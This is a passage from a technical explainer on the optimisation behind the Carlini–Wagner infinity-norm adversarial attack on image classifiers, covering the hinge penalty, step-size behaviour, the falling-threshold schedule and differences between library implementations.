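The even split saves no steps because the weights still add up to 1. With 3,072 tied values, each moves by only 0.01/3,072 per step. In another forum thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, a PyTorch developer recalls that min once gave every tied entry a gradient of 1. That isn't a subgradient, and the developers fixed it, but the same bug in a maximum would have lowered all the tied values in 5 steps.

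Each step of an attack normally takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000 steps for each value of c, so 15,360 steps is already over that limit, and 1,341,015 is about 134 times the limit.

These counts also hold only if the network keeps misclassifying the image while the values are lowered. In practice, lowering one value weakens the misclassification without reducing the norm, since the other 3,071 values are still at the maximum. Once the original class scores highest again, f has a nonzero gradient, which pushes the values back up.

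The step counts are calculated, but Liang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown. They attacked one CIFAR-10 image within a fixed budget of 0.03, using a solver that estimates curvature from past subgradients. The solver needed far fewer iterations and much less time when they replaced the limit on the infinity norm with a limit on each coordinate. They attribute the difference to sparse subgradients, which leave most variables unchanged at each step. This evidence is limited because they tested only one image and the norm was a constraint instead of the objective. They add that removing the infinity norm from the objective also works better for the minimum-norm problem.

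### Why logits don't help

The saturated softmax described earlier makes the gradient of f tiny in every coordinate. The norm's gradient has a different problem. When the perturbation is nonzero, the absolute values of the gradient's entries always add up to 1, but that total is concentrated in one coordinate. Multiplying the gradient by a constant leaves the other entries at zero, and switching f from probabilities to logits doesn't change the norm's gradient.

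### Smaller and decaying steps

A smaller step size reduces the swing between coordinates, but it makes the one-at-a-time problem worse. At 0.001 per step, the CIFAR-10 example takes 153,600 steps.

*Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) gives convergence guarantees for convex functions. With a constant step size α, the best value found eventually comes within G²α/2 of the minimum, where G is an upper bound on the length of the subgradients. For the infinity norm alone, G is 1, so a step size of 0.01 guarantees an eventual error of at most 0.005. If the step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough, for example as a/√k at step k, the error goes to zero, so decaying steps fix the oscillation, at least for convex problems.

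They don't fix the slow convergence. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes (RG/ε)² steps, where R is the straight-line distance from the start to the solution, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. In this problem, R also depends on the number of coordinates. If 3,072 coordinates each have to move by 0.05, then R² = 3,072 × 0.05² = 7.68, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 76,800 steps. With 268,203 coordinates, it takes about 6.7 million.

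These guarantees are pessimistic. Moving one value at a time by 0.01 gets within 0.01 of the target in 12,288 steps. But a decaying step size can take far longer. The values together have to fall by 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6, and if step k has size 0.01/√k, the steps don't add up to that much until about step 59 million.

Boyd and Mutapcic also ran the method on a small example, minimizing the maximum of 100 linear functions of 20 variables. They plotted up to 3,000 steps for several step-size rules and called the method very slow. They called it "pretty slow" even with a rule that uses the true minimum value, which an attacker wouldn't know.

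No cleverer choice of step size can improve the worst case by much. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) contains a proof that the error can still be of order LR/√N after N steps, where L limits how steep the function is. The proof covers every method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has received so far, and its hard case is very close to the infinity norm:

γ · (largest coordinate of x) + (α/2) · ‖x‖₂²

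Here γ and α are positive constants, and the search starts at zero. At the true minimum, every coordinate is slightly negative. But each subgradient reveals only one new coordinate, so if there are more than N coordinates, at least one is still zero after N steps. The largest coordinate is then at least zero, and the objective is still above its minimum. *Convex Optimization* (2014) has a similar proof, which holds only while the number of steps is no larger than the number of coordinates. Other methods can do much better with more steps than that, but a realistic attack on an image of 268,203 values never takes that many.

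*Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that if each query reveals a single coordinate, there are convex problems for which any method needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates.

All the positive guarantees assume convexity. A neural network's f isn't convex, so an attacker can't rely even on slow convergence to the minimum.

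### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past gradients, commonly multiplied by 0.9 before each new gradient is added. If two coordinates take turns as the largest, the norm's contribution to this total settles at about 5.3 for one and 4.7 for the other. These are nearly equal, so momentum can largely smooth out the two-coordinate oscillation.

Momentum decays too quickly to move all 3,072 coordinates together when each gradient affects only one. A coordinate's share of the momentum falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, so only a few dozen coordinates move noticeably at any moment. A single gradient moves its coordinate ten times as far in total as a plain step would, but a larger plain step has the same effect. Every coordinate still has to be the largest at least once, so the method needs at least 3,072 steps. The lower bound in *Lectures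 on optimization* also applies, since momentum only combines past gradients.

The results above come from calculations. Carlini and Wagner compared plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and all three gave solutions of the same quality. However, the tests they report in detail used the 2-norm, whose gradient does not have these gaps.

### Adam

Adam looks more promising because it adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. It divides a running average of the coordinate's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam was much faster than the other two optimizers, and 92% of the time it came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

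Adam would solve the CIFAR-10 example if all the coordinates started exactly tied. PyTorch would split the gradient evenly among them, Adam would scale each small gradient up to a full step, and the maximum would reach 0.45 in about 5 steps. But once the tie is broken, the norm's derivative is zero for every coordinate except the largest, and Adam can't scale up a zero. Adam also moves a coordinate too far if it rarely gets a gradient. At Adam's usual settings, after the first steps of a run, one isolated gradient of 1 moves its coordinate by about 32 times the nominal step. With a step size of 0.01, the coordinate falls from 0.50 to about 0.18 while the maximum stays where it was.

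Adam also weakens the control c is meant to provide. If a coordinate has never been the largest, its gradient comes from c · f alone. Adam divides this gradient by the gradient's own size, so c cancels out, and the coordinate moves by about one full step whether c is 0.01 or 100. The perturbation can therefore grow quickly in all coordinates at once until the attack succeeds, but afterwards the norm's gradient can shrink it in only one coordinate at a time.

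Few experiments test Adam directly on the naive objective. Carlini and Wagner used Adam almost exclusively, so they probably got their "very poor results" with it, though they don't say so. In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) report that Adam gave the smallest perturbations in the version of their attack that follows the norm's gradient. For the infinity norm, they nevertheless built another version, which handles the norm with a proximal step. They cite an error that falls as 1/T after T proximal steps, compared with 1/√T for subgradient steps.

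The slow rates apply to methods that get information about the objective only from subgradients. An attacker needs passes through the model to get information about f, but already knows the formula for the norm and can read every coordinate of δ without running the model. The attacker can therefore replace the norm with a term whose gradient is non-zero for all the large coordinates at once.

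## The hinge penalty and what it measures

Carlini and Wagner replaced the infinity norm with a sum over all coordinates:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The hinge penalty is the sum, over the coordinates of the perturbation δ, of the amount by which each coordinate's absolute value exceeds a threshold τ. Coordinates with absolute value τ or less add nothing. The threshold stays fixed during each run of gradient descent. For δ = (0.02, −0.06, 0.03) and τ = 0.025, the penalty is 0 + 0.035 + 0.005 = 0.04. In their slides for *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe call the same function of a single coordinate "deadzone-linear".

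The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper has δ_i where it should have |δ_i|. As written, it penalises only increases, so an attacker could turn any white pixel black without penalty. This is clearly a slip. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) print the formula with the absolute value in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, and Carlini (2016) sums the excess of the absolute change in *carlini.py*, an adapted copy of his original program. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) has the same slip in its formula for the infinity norm's subgradients.

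### Which coordinates get a gradient

The derivative of the penalty with respect to δ_i is

+1 if δ_i > τ

−1 if δ_i < −τ

0 if |δ_i| < τ

At exactly τ there is a kink. *attack_cw.py*, another implementation of the attack, computes this gradient explicitly and uses zero at the kink.

With τ = 0.025, the gradient of the hinge penalty at (0.02, −0.06, 0.03) is (0, −1, 1), whereas the gradient of the infinity norm is (0, −1, 0). A gradient step on the hinge shrinks every coordinate whose magnitude exceeds τ by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. With τ = 0.45, the hinge lowers all 3,072 values of the earlier CIFAR-10 example together, in 5 steps instead of 15,360.

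The hinge also stops two coordinates from repeatedly swapping places. From the earlier starting point, (0.50, 0.49), with c · f pushing both coordinates up at a rate of 0.5, a step size of 0.02 and τ = 0.45, both coordinates now fall by 0.01 per step until they reach 0.45, then alternate between 0.45 and 0.46. Carlini and Wagner's claim that the penalty prevents oscillation is slightly too strong. A coordinate can still oscillate around τ, but it no longer keeps the others from shrinking.

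The push is equal only with respect to δ. If the search runs over the tanh variables described earlier, as in *attack_cw.py*, the push is much weaker on pixels that are nearly black or white.

### How the penalty grows as τ falls

The table follows the same perturbation, (0.02, −0.06, 0.03), as τ falls from 1 to 0.

| τ | Hinge penalty | Coordinates above τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
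| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 3 |

At τ = 1 the penalty is zero for every valid image, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. As τ decreases, the penalty stays at zero until τ reaches 0.06, the infinity norm of this perturbation. Below 0.06 the penalty rises, slowly at first because only one coordinate exceeds τ in absolute value, and faster each time τ drops below the absolute value of another coordinate. At τ = 0 the penalty equals the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values.

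The infinity norm is thus the smallest threshold at which the penalty is zero. At any single threshold, the penalty measures the total excess, which can rank perturbations differently from the infinity norm. With τ = 0.05, a perturbation with one coordinate at 0.15 has a penalty of 0.10, and so does one with ten coordinates at 0.06, although their infinity norms are 0.15 and 0.06. If τ is far too low, the hinge behaves much like the 1-norm. Minimising the 1-norm tends to produce large changes to a few coordinates, whereas minimising the infinity norm tends to spread small changes over many.

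The penalty is piecewise linear in δ, with a kink wherever a coordinate reaches τ or −τ, so it is not a smooth surrogate. The infinity norm is also piecewise linear, but the hinge is easier to minimise because more coordinates get a gradient.

### Distance to a box

The perturbations with an infinity norm of at most τ form a box centred on zero, and τ is half its width. Clipping each coordinate of δ to the range from −τ to τ gives the nearest point in the box. For the example with τ = 0.025, this point is (0.02, −0.025, 0.025). Clipping changes the coordinates by 0, 0.035 and 0.005, which add up to 0.04, the value of the hinge penalty. In general, the hinge penalty is the 1-norm distance from δ to the box, and it is zero exactly when δ is in the box.

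The choice of the 1-norm matters. In the infinity norm, the distance to the box is max(‖δ‖∞ − τ, 0), or 0.035 in the example. This distance is also zero inside the box and positive outside, but its gradient outside the box is the same as the infinity norm's, with a single nonzero entry. Adding a threshold to the infinity norm would therefore not have helped.

Liang and colleagues replaced the limit on the infinity norm with a limit on each coordinate, which describes the same kind of box. The hinge penalty adds up the amounts by which the coordinates of δ go beyond their limits.

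### Why c drops out when a solution fits

The logit difference f6 and the hinge are never negative. The logit difference is zero exactly when the attack succeeds (ignoring exact ties between logits), and the hinge is zero exactly when δ is inside the box. Their weighted sum is therefore zero only if δ fools the network and its infinity norm is at most τ.

If a successful perturbation within τ exists, the minimum of the objective is zero, and its global minimisers are exactly the successful perturbations within τ. They are the same for every positive c, whether 0.001 or 1,000.

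In the 2-norm attack, c determines the solution itself. Take the linear example again, with w = (3, 1) and a lead of 2:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, 0)

Every successful perturbation has a positive distance here, so the total never reaches zero. For c below 0.4, the lowest point is c · (1.5, 0.5). With c = 0.2 this is (0.3, 0.1), which leaves a lead of 1, so the attack fails. For c of 0.4 or more, the lowest point is (0.6, 0.2), the successful perturbation with the smallest 2-norm. With the hinge and τ = 0.5, the lowest point is (0.5, 0.5) for every positive c.

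Carlini and Wagner don't make this argument. They say a good c still has to be chosen for the infinity norm, and their program searches for one. In practice c does matter, because it changes the path gradient descent takes.

Suppose the search starts at zero in the linear example, with τ = 0.5 and very small steps. With c = 0.2, the first coordinate rises to 0.5 and the hinge holds it there while the second rises to the same value. With c = 1, f pushes the first coordinate up three times as hard as the hinge pushes it down, so it rises past 0.5. The search reaches the class boundary at about (0.60, 0.21), then moves along it to (0.5, 0.5). With c = 0.001, the search moves toward the same point, but at a step size of 0.01 the second coordinate changes by only 0.00001 per step, so it needs 50,000 steps to reach 0.5, five times Carlini and Wagner's limit.

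On a real network, temporarily leaving the box can change where the search ends up. Na and colleagues tried eight values of c on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10 at every threshold. They also set Adam's initial step size to 0.01/c, because they found that the effective step size for the misclassification term had to stay constant. But Adam already cancels most of the effect of scaling the gradient, so this rule made the steps about a thousand times smaller at c = 100 than at c = 0.1. By trying different values of c, they were probably in large part testing different step sizes.

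Values of c also aren't comparable between programs. The Hyperion library takes the mean of the hinge terms instead of the sum, so for an image with 3,072 values, c = 1 in Hyperion corresponds to c = 3,072 in the formula above.

### What c decides when no solution fits

If τ is lowered to 0.4 in the linear example, a perturbation inside the box can reduce the lead by at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. This is less than 2, so no solution fits in the box and the objective can't reach zero. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 beyond τ adds 0.1 to the hinge penalty and takes 0.3c off the misclassification term, which lowers the objective only if c is above ⅓.

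If c is below ⅓, the lowest point is (0.4, 0.4), which stays within τ but doesn't fool the network. If c is above ⅓, the lowest point is about (0.53, 0.4), which fools the network but exceeds τ. Its infinity norm is larger than the true minimum of 0.5, but its hinge penalty is lower than that of (0.5, 0.5) because its total excess is 0.13 instead of 0.2. A successful perturbation outside the box may therefore not be the smallest one.

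For some values of c, the search can miss both goals. Suppose the limits on pixel values stop the first coordinate at 0.45:

| c | Lowest point | Hinge penalty | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| below ⅓ | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 |
| between ⅓ and 1 | (0.45, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| above 1 | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.30 | 0 |

In the middle row, the perturbation is too large and still doesn't work.

The program in *carlini.py* treats a run as a possible success when the whole objective falls below 0.0001c, which requires both terms to be tiny, and then checks the label. If the run fails and the hinge penalty is large, the perturbation has already left the box and a higher c would only push it further out, so the program stops. Otherwise, it multiplies c by 10 and tries again.

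### Exact penalty functions

Optimisation theorists have studied this kind of penalty, called an exact penalty, since the 1960s. A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. Bertsekas's textbook chapter *Convex Algorithms chap 1* (2019) introduces exact penalties as a way to turn a constrained convex problem into an equivalent unconstrained one.

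*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on optimisation, gives a simple example: minimise x subject to x ≥ 1. The penalised version is

minimise x + μ · max(1 − x, 0)

For μ above 1, the lowest point is x = 1, the correct answer. For μ below 1, the penalty is too weak and the objective keeps falling as x decreases. The critical value of 1 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint loosens. A theorem in the chapter extends this to many constraints and to functions that aren't convex. If the weight exceeds the largest multiplier, a local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised one. In the 2-norm example above, c had to reach 0.4 because the multiplier is 0.4.

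When a solution fits within τ, the hinge version has two constraints (fool the network and stay in the box) but nothing else to minimise. Since there is no objective that loosening a constraint could improve, both multipliers are zero and any positive weight is enough.

The hinge version also works without a condition that other penalties need. Burke shows that a finite weight is enough exactly when the problem is "calm", which roughly means that a small loosening of the constraint improves the objective at most in proportion. Suppose the input has a single value and the lead is (0.5 − δ)², which touches zero at δ = 0.5 without crossing it. With |δ| as the distance, the minimum for c above 1 is at δ = 0.5 − 1/(2c), which is below 0.5 for every finite c. With the hinge and τ = 0.5, every positive c gives exactly 0.5.

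Burke also gives a theorem, due to Clarke, that covers the case in which no solution fits. If a function never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then minimising it over a set gives the same answer as minimising the function plus K times the distance to the set everywhere, provided K is greater than L. Here the set is the box, the function is c · f, and K is 1. If no partial derivative of f exceeds M in absolute value, any c below 1/M keeps the lowest point inside the box. In the linear example M is 3, which gives the ⅓ found above. For these values of c, the hinge attack has the same solutions as a fixed-budget attack that minimises f with ε = τ.

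A penalty needs a kink to be exact when the objective and the constraint pull in opposite directions. As the textbook chapter proves, a smooth penalty has zero slope at the edge of the allowed region, so it can't balance the objective's slope there. Replacing the penalty in the example with (μ/2) · max(1 − x, 0)² moves the lowest point to 1 − 1/μ, which is always too small. As long as a solution fits within τ, however, the objective doesn't pull against the penalty, and a squared hinge would have the same global minimisers.

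### Local minima, confidence and the space below τ

This analysis describes the lowest point of the objective, which gradient descent may never reach. A network's f isn't convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum where the attack still fails, even though a solution exists elsewhere in the box. If that local minimum is strictly inside the box, the hinge penalty and its gradient are zero there, so changing c only rescales the slope of f and doesn't move the minimum. Starting from a different point can help. Carlini and Wagner report that trying several random starting points reduced the distances found by their 2-norm attack by 12% on average.

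In the earlier toy example with a lead of 1 − 4δ², the distance term |δ| pulls a search that starts at δ = 0.01 back to zero unless c is above 12.5. The hinge removes this pull below τ, so the same search moves outwards for any positive c. A search that starts at exactly δ = 0 still can't move, because the lead is flat there.

The argument about c also assumes a confidence margin κ of zero. With a positive κ, Carlini and Wagner's f goes down to −κ, so it is no longer zero at every success. *attack_cw.py* and *carlini.py* add κ before clipping at zero:

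f = max(Z_o − Z_t + κ, 0)

This differs from the paper's version only by a constant. It keeps f non-negative, but f is zero only when the target's logit leads by at least κ. In the linear example with κ = 1 and τ = 0.6, the box contains successful perturbations but none with a margin of 1. For c below ⅓, the objective is lowest at (0.6, 0.6), which succeeds with a margin of 0.4. For c above ⅓, it is lowest at (0.8, 0.6), which lies outside the box and has a larger margin than a search for the smallest perturbation needs.

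Even with κ = 0, the objective doesn't favour smaller perturbations below τ. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the attack as limiting perturbations to less than τ, which is all the hinge does. With τ = 0.6 in the linear example, gradient descent from zero moves in the direction (3, 1) and stops at about (0.6, 0.2), where the lead is gone. The perturbation (0.5, 0.5) is smaller in the infinity norm, but both have an objective value of zero, so gradient descent doesn't move from the first to the second. To find the smaller one, the attacker has to lower τ and run the search again.

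## The falling threshold and how programs run it

To find the smallest perturbation, Carlini and Wagner start with a high threshold and lower it after each success.

### The algorithm

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very low value, and start from the original image.
2. Run gradient descent on c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0).
3. If the network does not output the target class, double c and go back to step 2. If c passes a fixed cap, stop.
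4. If every |δ_i| is below τ, save δ, multiply τ by 0.9 and go back to step 2, starting from δ.
5. Otherwise, stop.

The attack returns the last δ it saved. Carlini and Wagner choose c in the same way for their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels, giving 10⁻⁴ as an example starting value and 10¹⁰ as a cap.

At τ = 1 the hinge is zero for every valid image, so the first run looks for any misclassified image, however large the perturbation. The hinge starts to penalize the perturbation's size when τ drops below the largest change that this run made to any pixel.

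The published procedure doubles c if the attack "fails", but the description doesn't specify whether a misclassified image that exceeds τ counts as a failure. The steps above assume that it doesn't. The test in step 4 is also stricter than it should be, because gradient descent tends to end with the largest coordinates at τ or slightly above it. A program that applied the test exactly could stop after a good run, so the test needs some tolerance.

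### A run by hand

In the linear example, w = (3, 1), the lead is 2 and the true minimum is 0.5. Suppose c stays at 1 and gradient descent takes very small steps.

| τ | Where the run ends | Largest change | Within τ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.200) | 0.600 | yes |
| 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 | (0.600, 0.200) | 0.600 | yes |
| 0.590 | (0.590, 0.229) | 0.590 | yes |
| 0.531 | (0.531, 0.406) | 0.531 | yes |
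| 0.478 | (0.507, 0.478) | 0.507 | no |

The first run ends at (0.6, 0.2), and the next four do nothing, because that point already lies within τ.

At τ = 0.590, the hinge starts to push the first coordinate down. As soon as it falls, the original class regains a small lead and f pushes both coordinates back up. Together, the two terms move δ along the class boundary, where 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 2, until the first coordinate reaches τ. The second coordinate rises by 0.03 for every 0.01 that the first falls. The run at τ = 0.531 continues this movement along the boundary.

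At τ = 0.478 no solution fits, since (0.478, 0.478) removes only 1.913 of the lead. The second coordinate stops rising at 0.478, because raising it by another 0.03 would add 0.03 to the hinge penalty and let the first coordinate fall by only 0.01. The first coordinate is still at 0.507, above τ, so the search stops and returns the perturbation saved from the previous run. Its largest change is 0.531, which is 6% above the minimum.

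A different c would not have fixed the last run. As before, the label changes only when c is above ⅓, and for those values the run ends at (0.507, 0.478).

Adam would do better than plain gradient descent on this example. It rescales each coordinate's gradient, so if the search runs over δ directly, both coordinates rise at the same rate and the first run ends close to (0.5, 0.5). Lowering the threshold then brings no further improvement. On a real network, the gradients change during the search and Adam's first result is further from the optimum, but its steps still spread the change over many coordinates from the start, which suits the infinity norm.

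### Keeping the best success

The failed run in the example ended with a misclassified input whose largest change was 0.507, only 1.4% above the minimum. The published algorithm discards this result because the change exceeds τ = 0.478. A program that stored the smallest successful perturbation found so far would return it without extra queries.

A failed run does not always end this well, though. In the earlier linear classifier on CIFAR-10, with weights that average 0.02 in absolute value and a lead of 2, the smallest perturbation has size 0.0326. At τ = 0.031, a perturbation inside the box can remove at most 1.905 of the lead, which leaves 0.095. The hinge penalty depends only on the total excess, so it is smallest when the coordinate with the largest weight removes all of the remaining lead. If that weight is 0.1 and c is above 10, the coordinate has to rise by another 0.95, nearly the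 full range of a pixel value.

Gradient descent may still pass through better points on its way there. At the start of the run, coordinates below τ can rise without penalty while those above it fall, and the maximum shrinks as long as this continues. It is therefore worth checking the perturbation at every step, not only at the end of the run.

### What the factor of 0.9 costs

Let r be the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and suppose every run finds a solution whenever one fits within τ. If τ is the last threshold that succeeds, then the next one, 0.9τ, fails, so 0.9τ is less than r. The returned perturbation is no larger than τ, which is less than r/0.9 ≈ 1.111r. The schedule alone can therefore make the returned perturbation up to about 11% larger than the smallest one.

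The size of the gap depends on where r falls between two thresholds. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale, and each run ends at its threshold, the average gap is 5.5%. A factor closer to 1 narrows the gap but needs more runs. The last column gives the number of runs for r = 0.03, including the final failed run.

| Factor | Largest gap | Average gap | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
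| 0.5 | 100% | 44% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 5.5% | 35 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 70 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 350 |

An 11% gap can change a result on a robustness curve. If the smallest perturbation for an image is 0.030 and the search returns 0.033, the image counts as robust at 8/255 (about 0.0314) when it isn't.

Bisection would narrow the gap with less computation than a factor of 0.99. After the first failure, the program could try a threshold between the last success and the failure, and keep halving the interval. In the example, the geometric mean of 0.531 and 0.478 is 0.504. A solution exists at that threshold, so one more run would reduce the gap from 6% to under 1%. Four such runs reduce the largest possible gap from 11% to about 0.7%.

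The 11% bound covers only the error from the schedule, so the result can be further off if a run misses a solution that exists. For example, an input with a single value might have a lead that peaks just below δ = 0 and falls to zero at −0.3 and 0.6. Gradient descent starting from δ = 0 increases δ and finds 0.6. At lower thresholds it stays on that side, so the search returns a perturbation twice as large as the smallest one.

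### Starting from the previous solution

Each run after the first starts from the perturbation the previous run found. Carlini and Wagner call this a warm start. Lowering τ by 10% usually leaves the old solution close to a new one. In the example, when τ falls from 0.590 to 0.531, the second coordinate has to rise by 0.177, but it would have to rise by 0.406 if the run started from the original image. Carlini and Wagner report that warm starts make the whole infinity-norm search about as fast as their 2-norm attack run from a single starting point.

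Programs usually carry c over from one run to the next as well. The released program for the attack that counts changed pixels, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), can halve c after each success, but this option is off by default for speed. If an early run needs a large c, every later run starts with it, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

When c doubles, the program continues from where the failed run ended, not from the last success, and keeps Adam's running averages. Hyperion works the same way, but at each new threshold it creates a fresh optimiser and adds a little random noise to the starting point.

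### How the programs differ

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library of attacks and defences, documents a version of the infinity-norm attack with a falling threshold. The table compares that version's default settings with those of four other programs. It includes *l0_attack.py*, which has no threshold, because that file has Carlini's own settings for doubling c.

| Program | First c | After a failure | Largest c | Steps per run |
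|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, *l0_attack.py* | 0.001 | × 2 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Carlini, *carlini.py* | 0.001 | × 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| *attack_cw.py* | 0.01 | × 10, then bisection | none | 1,000 |
| Hyperion | 0.001 | × 2 | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.00001 | × 2 | 20 | 10 |

The default in the last row is ten steps per run, a thousandth of the number Hyperion allows. If a tester keeps that default, a failure may reflect the short run more than the network.

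Na and colleagues tried a fixed list of c values at every threshold, which protects against a bad c but requires several runs even when the first one succeeds.

#### Jumping to the achieved maximum

Both *attack_cw.py* and Hyperion lower the threshold faster than the published algorithm. After a success, they measure the largest change in the new perturbation. If it is below τ, they set τ to that value before multiplying τ by 0.9. Since *attack_cw.py* follows Carlini's reference program, this extra reduction probably comes from that program.

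In the linear example, τ jumps from 1 to 0.54 and then drops to 0.486, where the run fails, so the search takes three runs instead of eight. It returns 0.54, slightly worse than 0.531, only because the thresholds happen to fall at different values. The 11% bound still holds because each new threshold is 0.9 times the size of a perturbation already found. If the first run on an image finds a perturbation whose largest change is 0.1, the jump skips 21 runs that would have done nothing.

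Both programs also stop once τ is 1/256 or lower. This is just under one step of an 8-bit image, so neither program can trace the part of a robustness curve well below one step.

#### What counts as a success

The most consequential difference is the test that ends a run. Carlini's *carlini.py* accepts only a perturbation that fools the network and lies almost entirely within τ. This adapted copy keeps τ fixed at 0.3, which makes it a fixed-budget attack. It also has a bug when early stopping is turned off. It compares the step number with c − 1, where it presumably should use the number of steps, so almost every run would count as a failure.

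Hyperion counts a run as a success if the misclassification term f is below 0.0001, however far the perturbation extends beyond τ. So even when no adversarial perturbation fits within τ, a high enough c still produces a "success", and the program saves it and lowers τ again. It also returns the latest success, which may not have the smallest perturbation.

On the linear example, with plain gradient descent and every run finished, the largest change would fall from 0.6 to 0.54 to 0.505. It would then rise to 0.521 at the next threshold and reach about 0.665 as τ approached 1/256, so the search would end with a worse answer than its first run gave. At τ = 0 the hinge is the 1-norm, whose solution here is (0.667, 0).

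By default, Hyperion ends a run at the first step where f is below 0.0001. This avoids most of this drift, but a warm start is already misclassified, or very nearly so, and the run can end almost at once, before the hinge has pulled any coordinate below τ. The threshold still falls, and the final perturbation may be much closer to the first successful one than to the smallest one.

*attack_cw.py* is looser still, because a run succeeds if the network misclassifies the image at any step. But it is built on Foolbox, a library of attacks that records the closest adversarial example from any pass through the model, so a bad final step doesn't worsen the result. In the linear example, the program could return the 0.507 that the published algorithm discards.

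#### Swapped loops

The published algorithm adjusts c inside the loop over τ, but *attack_cw.py* puts the loop over c on the outside. It tries five values of c, lowering τ for each one until a run fails. Each time it changes c, it starts again from the original image, at the threshold where the search last failed.

Once any threshold has succeeded, the program treats c as large enough and tries only smaller values. If c = 0.01 succeeds at τ = 1 and fails at a lower threshold, the program next tries 0.005 at that threshold, then 0.0075 if that fails too, and it never goes above 0.01. This is odd, because a larger c would be the more natural choice after a run that couldn't fool the network within its 1,000 steps.

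#### Averaging the hinge

As noted earlier, Hyperion averages the hinge terms, which multiplies the effective c by the number of input values n:

(1/n) · Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0) + c · f = (1/n) · [Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0) + nc · f]

The factor 1/n in front of the brackets has almost no effect under Adam. Hyperion and *carlini.py* both start c at 0.001, but on a CIFAR-10 image Hyperion's c acts like 3.07 in the summed version. After three doublings, it exceeds the cap of 20 in *carlini.py*. On an image with 268,203 values, Hyperion's starting c acts like 268.

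The search therefore starts at a value that Carlini and Wagner's search would reach only after many failures. Hyperion never tries the low values that let the hinge hold coordinates near τ, and the same setting has a different effect for each input size. To reproduce the published search, a user would have to divide the starting value and the cap by n.

#### One name for two attacks

Version 1.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had an attack with the same class name, CarliniLInfMethod, but it used no hinge or threshold schedule. The user chose a limit ε, and the program wrote each pixel value as a scaled tanh of a new variable, which kept the value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. For a pixel at 0.98 and ε = 0.05, the allowed range was 0.93 to 1. Because the tanh enforced the limit, the program only had to minimise f.

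Unlike the hinge, this construction guarantees that the result stays within ε. But it is a fixed-budget attack, so it does nothing to favor a perturbation of 0.01 over one of 0.05. According to the changelog on PyUp, the library later replaced it, and the documented settings now include a starting c, a cap and a factor for shrinking τ. Published results for "the Carlini–Wagner infinity-norm attack" from this library could therefore come from either attack, depending on the version used.

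Rony's adversarial-library, a PyTorch collection, also has an infinity-norm version. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, classes it as a minimum-norm attack.

### Counting the cost

The algorithm has three nested loops, over τ, c and the steps of gradient descent. Multiplying τ by 0.9 each time gives 53 thresholds from 1 down to the floor of 1/256. Hyperion doubles c each time, which gives 31 values below its cap. If the program tried every c at every threshold, it would need 1,643 runs of gradient descent.

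Carrying c over avoids this. Each run either succeeds and lowers τ, or fails and permanently doubles c. A search can have at most 53 successes and 31 failures, for a total of 84 runs. At 10,000 steps each, these could still take 840,000 steps. Real searches take far fewer, since successful runs usually stop early and the jump skips thresholds.

The final failure can take more computation than any other part of the search. If a program requires the perturbation to lie within τ and no solution fits, it may try every remaining value of c before it stops. With the settings in *l0_attack.py*, that could mean 31 runs of 1,000 steps with no improvement. *carlini.py* avoids much of this computation by stopping as soon as the hinge penalty is large.

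Carlini and Wagner give only rough timings because they had optimised some programs much more than others. Their 2-norm program ran hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, while their infinity-norm program handled one image at a time. The infinity-norm attack was about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign, which takes many small steps of equal size in every coordinate and clips the result to a limit ε. Their 2-norm and infinity-norm attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks. No attack took more than a few minutes on one image.

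Batching is harder with a falling threshold because each image has its own τ and c and stops at a different point. Hyperion and *attack_cw.py* process images one at a time. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added a batch-size setting to its attack in version 1.10.2, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI, but the default is still a single image.

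## Other substitutes for the maximum

The hinge gives every coordinate above τ a full-strength gradient, but it requires lowering τ. The usual alternative in optimisation is a smooth function that approximates the maximum and needs no threshold. Each of these functions has a parameter that controls how close the approximation is. The closer it is, the fewer coordinates get a useful gradient.

### The p-norm

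The p-norm generalises straight-line length:

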